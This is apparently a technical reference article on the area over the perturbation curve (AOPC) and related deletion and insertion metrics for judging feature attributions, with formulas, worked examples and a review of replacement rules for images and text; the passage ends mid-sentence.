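# The Area Over the Perturbation Curve (AOPC): How Deletion Metrics Score Feature Attributions, and What They Cost on Large Models

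## Feature attributions and why they need a test

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is a score for judging feature attributions, which explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution. To compute AOPC, an evaluator removes parts of the input in order, highest number first, runs the model again after each removal, and averages the drop in its output. A large average drop counts in the attribution's favour. Samek, Binder and colleagues introduced the score in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) to compare explanations of image classifiers. By 2024 it had spread to language models, where Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues called it a standard metric in *Normalized AOPC* (2024).

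Researchers need such a score because the many methods for producing feature attributions often give different results for the same prediction, and for most models nobody knows the correct attribution.

### What an attribution looks like

A feature can be a pixel, an image region, a word, a token or a column in a table. For a model $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image.

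In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into two topics, Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. For one message, though, the attribution gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

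The same researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When the classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf, the attribution highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw attributions like this one, and 3 did afterwards.

### Passes and scores

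A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. The input enters at the first layer, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer gives the output. A backward pass goes through the layers from the output to the input. It usually computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. A backward pass requires access to the model's internals. AOPC itself needs only forward passes, which anyone who can query the model can run.

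A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded number for each class, called the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the logarithm of $p_k$ is the log-probability. "The model's score" may mean any of these three quantities. In each case, it is the score for the class that the model predicted for the original input, even if the model would predict a different class for an altered input (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

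Whether the score is a logit or a probability can change how large an effect looks. Suppose there are two classes and the rival class has a logit of 0. If removing a word lowers the predicted class's logit from 10 to 6, its probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. A drop from 2 to −2 is the same size in logits, but it lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

### The main explanation methods

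The simplest methods use the gradient directly, since one backward pass gives it for every feature at once. The trouble is that the output can be flat at the input even though it climbed on the way there. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature there is gets no credit for the whole change. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

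$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and the feature in the example gets its full 1.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, typically in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays constant down to the pixels. Pixels that are evidence against the class can receive negative scores. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this method with the plain gradient, using a photograph of a car as the example. The gradient shows what would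 make the image more or less of a car, while relevance propagation shows what makes it a car.

Occlusion covers or deletes one feature or patch at a time, runs the model, and records the drop in the score, so it needs no backward pass.

LIME, the method behind the newsgroup and husky examples, switches off random subsets of words or image regions and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

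Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. A feature's score is the average difference it makes when it joins the others, over every possible set of others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

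The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people estimate the sum from a sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces KernelSHAP, which estimates the sum with a regression like LIME's, but with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values.

### Different scores for the same prediction

These methods can disagree even on a very small model. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input at (1, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half. Occlusion gives each feature a full 1, since setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the first two results,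 call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

On realistic models, attribution methods can disagree widely. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four data sets of tables, text and images. For a news-topic classifier, they took the eleven words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text, and measured the share that two methods put at the same rank. For most pairs of methods, it was under 0.1. On images, they ranked every pixel by integrated gradients and by SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.001.

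Some of this disagreement comes from how it was measured. A word that shifts by one place counts as a complete mismatch, yet across all the words in the news texts, LIME's rankings still correlated with those of other methods at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But both methods fit a linear model to the outputs for masked image regions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered explanations that disagreed. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, practitioners either resolved such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

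Several theorems single out an attribution method, but they favour different ones. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties they consider desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from results like these that it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right for dividing credit between features that act together, as in the minimum example. It is less convincing for cruder mistakes. If a method gives its top score to a word that has no effect on the model in any combination, choosing different axioms does little to justify that score.

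The direct way to catch such mistakes is to compare an attribution with the true contributions, which is possible for a few models. In a linear model, each feature contributes its value times its coefficient. In Edin and colleagues' example, $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, the true attributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 when every feature equals 1. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one text, and LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. Success on one simple model does not guarantee success on another. In the same experiment, a greedy procedure that removes words one at a time performed about as well as another baseline on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

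Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, consider it generally impossible to collect true explanations of a deep network's decisions, because an expert would first have to understand how the network makes them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that choosing the method whose explanations make the most sense to people is a mistake, because it tests plausibility instead of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

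The newsgroup classifier shows that an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. An attribution that highlighted religious vocabulary would have looked sensible while hiding the classifier's reliance on message headers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no reason for suspicion. Credit decisions raise a similar issue. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

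Better human performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, even though every explanation was false. The same objection applies to checking an image attribution against a hand-drawn outline of the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the attribution gives some of the credit to the leaf, which may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

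Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of judging it faithful or unfaithful. AOPC is such a measure, although it captures only one sense of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and trace this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open.

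### Removing what mattered

An evaluator can test an attribution without knowing the true explanation. If the attribution is right, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output, and removing those it ranks lowest should leave the output about the same. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as the erasure test. Unlike a comparison with human judgement, it works equally well when the model's prediction is wrong, because it tests only what the prediction depended on.

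The test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. When features interact, deletion may fail to distinguish between two rankings. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$, removing either feature first takes the output to 0, so the test cannot show whether integrated gradients was right to rank $x_1$ higher. The choice of removal method also matters, because blanking out a region can make an image so strange that the score falls for that reason alone.

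The principle holds in the linear example, where the output starts at 1. If the evaluator sets features to zero in order of their true attributions, largest first, the output falls to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and then 0. Both orders end at 0, but the output falls faster with the better ranking.

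## How an AOPC score is computed

AOPC turns the speed of that fall into a number. For one input, an evaluator:

1. ranks the features by attribution score, highest first;
2. removes the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, without putting anything back;
3. runs the model on each altered input and records its score for the class it originally predicted;
4. subtracts each recorded score from the original score and averages the differences.

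Plotting the recorded scores against the number of features removed gives the perturbation curve. The last step averages the gap between this curve and a horizontal line at the original score, which is why the metric is called the "area over the curve".

### From pixel flipping to a formula

Bach and colleagues first used the procedure to check layer-wise relevance propagation, the explanation method they were introducing. They tested it on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black. Almost every pixel was close to one of these extremes, so they could "flip" it by multiplying its value by −1. Flipping the pixels with the highest attributions made the network's score for the correct digit fall sharply, and turned threes into eights. The score fell much more slowly when they began with the pixels whose attributions were nearest zero. They presented the results as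 a set of curves and called the analysis "semi-quantitative".

Flipping does not carry over to photographs. A mid-grey pixel has a value of 0 on this scale, and multiplying it by −1 changes nothing. In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues therefore replaced the flip with any operation $g$ that destroys the information at a chosen place, and allowed that place to be a region instead of a single pixel. If $r_1, \dots, r_L$ are the regions in order of attribution, the altered images are

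$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L$$

They named this order "most relevant first" and summarised the curve as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $L$ is the number of removal steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images in the data set. The sum has $L+1$ terms because it includes $k = 0$, when the image is intact and the term is always zero.

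In their experiments, each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and $g$ filled it with random noise. They removed the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of the noise. They stopped at 100 because they cared about how a method sorts the most relevant regions, not the irrelevant ones. They also plotted AOPC for every number of steps up to 100, relative to the random baseline, the score for removing regions in random order.

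Many later tests follow the same pattern. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats word deletion, masking top-ranked pixels and several other tests as variations of pixel flipping.

### The linear example by hand

The linear model from the previous section, $f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ with every feature equal to 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Its true attributions are its weights, and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

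| Removal step | Most relevant first | Score | Drop | Least relevant first | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 0.0 | – | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | remove $x_4$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | remove $x_3$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | remove $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | remove $x_1$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | remove $x_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | remove $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | remove $x_3$ | 0.0 | 1.0 | remove $x_4$ | 0.0 | 1.0 |

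With the most relevant feature first, the four drops add up to 3.0, and their mean is 0.75. With the least relevant first, they add up to 2.0, and their mean is 0.50. These are the values that Edin and colleagues report, because their formula leaves out step 0 and divides by the number of features $N$:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x) - f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

The 2015 formula divides the same sums by 5, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. For a curve with $L$ steps, the older score is $L/(L+1)$ times the newer one, so it is about 1% lower with 100 steps and a sixth lower with five.

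The random baseline also depends on the convention. Removing the four features in random order takes away a quarter of the total at each step on average, so the expected cumulative drops are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.625, or 0.50 under the 2015 formula. A score of 0.60 is therefore the best possible result under the 2015 formula but worse than chance under the other convention.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

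DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets, split the removal test into two measures. They start from a rationale $r$, a set of words that an explanation singles out, and let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class. Writing $x \setminus r$ for the text without those words, they define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

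A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on those words. A low sufficiency score means the words alone are enough to support the prediction, so lower sufficiency is better, despite the name.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results when a text repeats itself. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one of the three adjectives barely affects a sentiment classifier, since the other two remain. A rationale containing only one adjective would therefore have poor comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency could be excellent. Comprehensiveness should recover once the rationale includes all three adjectives, which a test with a single cutoff would miss.

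An attribution gives every word a score, so someone has to choose where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cutoff at the average length of the rationales that human annotators had marked in each data set. To avoid relying on one cutoff, they then borrowed the averaging from the image work. They take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens as rationales $r_1$ to $r_5$ and compute

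$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)$$

where $|B| = 5$ is the number of these bins. They define the sufficiency version analogously and call both AOPC.

Percentages make long and short texts only partly comparable. The benchmark's movie reviews average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another of the benchmark's data sets, average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

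Scores can be negative. On a data set of medical trial reports, gradient attributions received a sufficiency of −0.138, which means that the model was more confident, on average, when given only the selected tokens than when given the whole article. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the words that supposedly justified the model's prediction made it more confident.

### Removing from the bottom

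Keeping the top $k$ of $N$ features is the same as removing the bottom $N - k$. If the evaluator goes through every possible $k$, sufficiency is therefore AOPC in the least-relevant-first order, which is how Edin and colleagues define it. The five *ERASER* sufficiency bins cover only the second half of the least-relevant-first curve, because keeping the top 1 to 50% of a text means removing the bottom 99 to 50%. The comprehensiveness bins all fall in the first half of the most-relevant-first curve.

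The sufficiency reported for a perfect attribution also depends on which ends of the curve the average includes. In the linear example, keeping the top zero, one, two, three or four features gives drops of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Zhou and Shah's formula averages all five, for a sufficiency of 0.40. Leaving out the last case, where all four features are kept, gives Edin and colleagues' 0.50. Leaving out the first case instead, where no features are kept, gives 0.25.

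A good attribution should do well in both orders, so the two scores can be combined into one. Zhou and Shah subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives the area between the two removal curves. In their convention, this is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the linear example. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this area as a separate variant, along with a version that gives more weight to the early steps.

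The subtraction is also useful because it gives random attributions a score of about zero. On the sentiment classifier that Zhou and Shah tested, random rankings received a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212, a difference of 0.006. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the expected difference is exactly zero, regardless of how the features interact.

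Hama and colleagues also propose measuring the area between a single curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. In an additive model, where each feature's effect is independent of the rest, random orders score zero on this measure too, but they may not when features interact. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, removing either feature takes the output straight to 0, so the curves for both orders fall below the straight line, and both orders score well even though neither ranking contains any information. The area between the two removal orders is correctly zero in this example.

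### Deletion and insertion areas

Other researchers measure the area under the curve instead of the area over it. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) did so, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls the measure PF-AUC, where PF stands for pixel flipping. An attribution scores better on this measure when the area is smaller.

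Many image papers use the version from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced an explanation method of that name. *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) gives the procedure as pseudocode. For the deletion score, the evaluator sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step, most relevant first, until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of steps completed. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A higher insertion score is better, since a good ranking should raise the probability early.

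The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, but the area equals the share of the image that has to be deleted to bring the probability to 0 only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops all at once. A steady decline that starts at the first pixel can have the same area. Hama and colleagues still read the area as a share of the image for a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, saying that about 27% of the pixels have to be removed before the network no longer recognizes the bird at all.

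Converting between AOPC and the deletion area is easy when both use the same removals. Rearranging the 2015 formula for one input gives

$$\text{AOPC} = f(x) - \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve. In the linear example the average height is 0.40, and 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the evaluator joins the points with straight lines and adds up the trapezoids below them, the deletion area $D$ is slightly different:

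$$D = \frac{1}{L} \left[ (L+1)\big(f(x) - \text{AOPC}\big) - \frac{f(x) + f\big(x^{(L)}\big)}{2} \right]$$

This comes to (5 × 0.40 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. For a fixed model and data set, the average original score is the same for every explanation method, so subtracting from it reverses the scale but doesn't change how the methods rank.

Hama and colleagues point out that the choice between a plain sum and the trapezoidal rule cannot favour one removal order over another, because every order starts at the intact input and ends at the blank one. Their argument requires the evaluator to remove everything. If removal stops early, the last score depends on the order, and the two methods can disagree about which curve is lower. Suppose one order produces scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 over two steps, and another produces 1, 0.7 and 0.25. The second has the lower plain average (0.65 against 0.67), but the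 first has the lower average under the trapezoidal rule (0.63 against 0.66).

Insertion, which puts features back with the most relevant first, passes through the same inputs as removing them with the least relevant first, but in reverse order. DFKI's catalogue calls the two functionally equivalent. In the linear example, both trapezoid areas are 0.625. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) also reports identical areas for removing and generating text, using methods that score each feature separately.

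This holds only if both tests use the same blank input, and the tests in *RISE* do not. Deletion ends with a black image, while insertion starts with a blurred one, so the difference between the two scores is not the area between the curves for the two removal orders. Insertion tests also differ in their starting images. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes another procedure that blurs the starting image segment by segment, with different noise in each segment. One version of that procedure records accuracy instead of the softmax probability.

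### Only the order matters

These formulas use the attribution scores only to set the order in which features are removed. Zhou and Shah call such metrics value-agnostic. In the linear example, the attributions (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (2, 3, 1, 400) receive the same AOPC, although the second gives almost all the credit to one feature. With $N$ features, a given input has at most $N!$ possible AOPC scores, one for each order.

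Rescaling an attribution therefore has no effect on AOPC, as long as the order stays the same. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list normalization among the settings that users of faithfulness metrics must choose. Standardizing by the mean and standard deviation can affect a metric that takes the difference between the size of an attribution and the size of the drop, but it cannot change an AOPC score because it preserves the order.

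Ranking features by the absolute values of their attributions can change the score, even when the attributions are correct. Suppose the features of a linear model contribute 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 to an output of 1, so that the last one is evidence against the class. If the evaluator keeps the signs, the negative feature is removed last, and the cumulative drops are 0.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.025. If the evaluator ranks by absolute value, the negative feature is removed third, which pushes the output back up, and the drops are 0.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.85.

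Some attribution methods give only non-negative scores, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. One example is the version of the gradient that Samek and colleagues tested in 2015, which combines a pixel's three colour channels into a single length.

Signs also change what "least relevant" means. Bach and colleagues removed the pixels with scores nearest zero, reasoning that these should hardly matter, so the ideal curve is flat. Another reasonable test is to sort by signed score and start from the bottom. This removes the strongest counterevidence first, so the ideal curve rises, as in the example just given, where the output goes from 1 to 1.4.

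When features interact, ranking them by a particular theory of credit, such as Shapley values, may not maximise the score. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features, illustrated here with simple numbers. The model's output is 0 for a blank input, and adding each feature alone raises it by 3, 2 and 1. The first two overlap, so together they add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. Swapping the second and third features gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all possible orders, while a removal curve follows just one, so a method that computed Shapley values perfectly could still score lower than one that did not. Hama and colleagues regard the two measures as reasonable proxies for each other and consider neither wrong.

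### Why published scores are hard to compare

The formula leaves several settings open, and papers fill them in differently.

| Source | Removed at each step | Last step | Score | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues (2015) | one 9 × 9 region | 100 regions | class score | mean drop, counting step 0 |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | a fixed number of pixels | nothing left | probability | area under the curve |
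| DeYoung and colleagues | up to 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% of tokens | 50% | probability | mean drop, counting step 0 |
| Edin and colleagues | one feature | nothing left | model output | mean drop, without step 0 |

The choice of step size depends partly on compute, since smaller steps need more forward passes. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that removing only a few pixels at a time can trigger adversarial effects, where a tiny change to an image causes a large change in the output. Very large steps make the curve too coarse to distinguish one explanation from another. Some researchers remove as many pixels per step as the image is wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 224 steps.

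Step size alone can change the score. If the evaluator removes the features of the linear example two at a time, the drops are 0.7 and 1.0, and their mean is 0.85, up from 0.75. Including step 0 in the mean reverses the effect, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

The stopping point can decide which method scores best. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compared three methods on image classifiers and found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall, but then levelled off. It therefore compares better with the other methods if the evaluator stops after the first few per cent of the pixels than if they continue to the end.

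The choice between probabilities and logits can also change which of two rankings scores higher. Suppose the weights of the linear example are multiplied by ten, so that the features contribute 2, 3, 1 and 4, and the output is treated as a logit, with the rival class at 0. Ranking A removes the contributions in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, and ranking B in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, starting with the least important feature. Leaving out step 0, the mean drop in the logit is 6.75 for A and 6.00 for B, but the mean drop in probability is 0.142 for A and 0.156 for B. B scores higher on probability because the probability hardly moves until the logit gets close to zero, and by the third step B's logit is down to 2 while A's is still at 3.

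The correct ranking comes first on both scales, with 7.5 and 0.205. Hama and colleagues prove that when an additive model is passed through an increasing function, as in logistic regression, the same order is best before and after the transformation. The scale therefore matters for choosing among imperfect rankings, which is the metric's main use.

Software adds its own conventions. In ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of text models, the AOPC functions use the softmax probability and average the drops over the cutoffs the user supplies. They do not count step 0, so with the five *ERASER* bins the library's comprehensiveness is 1.2 times what the benchmark's formula gives. If two cutoffs in a row select the same tokens, as 1% and 5% may do in a short sentence, the library skips the second. It can delete or mask tokens, and it can restrict the rationale to tokens with positive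 scores. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for the text-model toolkit EvalxNLP, describes a "soft" sufficiency, which partly perturbs the less important tokens instead of removing them.

With uneven bins, an AOPC score can differ from the average drop measured on a curve drawn to scale. Suppose a text's score drops by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 when the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of its tokens are removed. The *ERASER* formula gives 0.25, and ferret gives 0.30. Drawing the curve to scale and averaging the drop over the first half of the text gives 0.38, because the range from 20 to 50% takes up most of the plot but counts as only one bin in the other two averages.

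## What it means to remove a feature

An image network needs a number for every pixel, so an evaluator can only remove a pixel by replacing its value. Setting a pixel to zero turns it black, and the network may have learned something about black. AOPC therefore measures the effect of replacing a feature, and the replacement rule determines the new value. With the same model, data and explanation method, a different rule can turn a good score into one that is worse than chance.

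### Replacement rules for images

The simplest rules fill the gap with black, random noise or the average colour of the data set, regardless of the picture around it. The right choice depends on the images. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that black pixels may change nothing where the background is already black. Blurring is gentler because it removes detail but keeps the rough colours. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares five rules, from a flat colour to a modern image generator.

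| Rule | What goes into the gap | Does it depend on the rest of the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average colour of the data set | no |
| Training image | pixels from a random training image | no |
| Histogram | one colour drawn from the image itself | yes |
| Simple inpainting | a continuation of the surrounding pixels | yes |
| Diffusion | content that an image generator produces to fit the rest | yes |

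Some of these rules involve chance, so the score after a removal is an average over possible fills. If $x_S$ is the part of the image that remains and $q$ is the distribution that the fill $X$ comes from, then

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\big[ f(x_S, X) \big]$$

There are drawbacks both to letting $q$ depend on $x_S$ and to keeping it independent. Suppose the evaluator removes a dog's head from a photograph. If the fill doesn't depend on the rest of the picture, it may put a car door where the head was. If it does, it may put another dog's head there, and the score for "dog" will hardly change. That is a sensible measure of how much the head adds to what the rest of the picture already shows, but it doesn't show whether the model was using the head.

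Blücher and colleagues compared the rules by removing patches in random order and measuring how much of the model's score for the original class remained, averaged over the whole curve. The diffusion fill preserved the most of the score and the training-image fill the least. The patches pasted from training images were real photographic content, but they didn't match their surroundings, which disrupted the network's predictions. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so they can leave patches out instead of filling them. On one such model, omission gave results close to those of the diffusion fill.

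A high surviving score, which Blücher and colleagues treat as a sign that a rule is reliable, can also mean that the rule failed to remove the information. For example, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each image segment with its own average colour hid less from the model than filling all segments with the same colour. This fill hid even less when the segments were smaller, because a small segment is already close to a single colour.

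Synthetic images avoid the dilemma. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a data set of artificial birds from which an evaluator can remove a whole body part and still have a complete picture. Nobody can do this with an ordinary photograph. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* concludes that there is no theoretical basis for treating any fill as free of information, and that every fill is a compromise.

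### Replacement rules for text

In text, an evaluator can delete a word and close the gap, because language models accept sequences of different lengths. However, the remaining words often don't form a sentence.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares deletion with four alternatives. One replaces each removed token with the mask token, a placeholder used in the initial training of some language models. Another replaces the token's internal vector with zeros. A third leaves the token in place but changes the attention mask to stop the model from using it. The fourth fills the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averages the classifier's predictions over the proposals.

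They tested the rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learned by filling in hidden words. They trained ten copies of each, with different random seeds, on each of two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST-2). Then they removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since every rule removed the same tokens, they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how much each rule's inputs differed from the model's training data.

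The attention mask and the mask token did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best rule ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. The proposed words, which should read most like real text, were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

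That last result suggests that accuracy depends on more than how strange the input is. If "superb" is removed from "a superb film" and the language model fills the gap with "dull", the new phrase is natural but has the opposite meaning. The pasted photographs had the same problem.

### The out-of-distribution objection

A model may behave erratically on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When the score falls after a removal, the cause may therefore be the missing information or the unfamiliarity of the altered input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the second effect can be large. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged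 in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information the task required, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

An input unlike a model's training data can also raise the model's score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that a classifier of handwritten digits may be 91% confident about an image of pure noise.

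The experiments in *A Unified Study* suggest that strangeness affects some removal orders more than others, which makes it a bigger problem for comparing explanation methods. They compared six methods with random masking on ImageNet, filling the removed pixels with zeros or noise. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, produces a coarse heat map from a network's late layers. At first, random masking lowered the score of VGG-16, another standard image network, faster than masking by Grad-CAM did, but the gap shrank as more pixels were removed.

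The likely reason is the pattern of the masked pixels. Grad-CAM selects solid areas, while random masking scatters isolated dots over the whole image. The three methods that did best in the comparison, all based on gradients, also select isolated pixels. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the content, one test masked random pixels within the area Grad-CAM ranked highest, which covered 15,000 to 30,000 of about 50,000 pixels. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM or fully random masking. The lead over Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the area was masked, and it vanished once the whole area was masked and no isolated pixels remained. Both the content and the scatter contributed to the drop, so a method can score better simply by producing scattered attributions.

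### Two rules, two verdicts on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much the replacement rule matters for text. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and treat the rest in one of two ways. Deletion drops them. Retrieval infill swaps each one for a token from another text in the data set, after filtering out words that give away the label. They then compute the share of the original score that survives,

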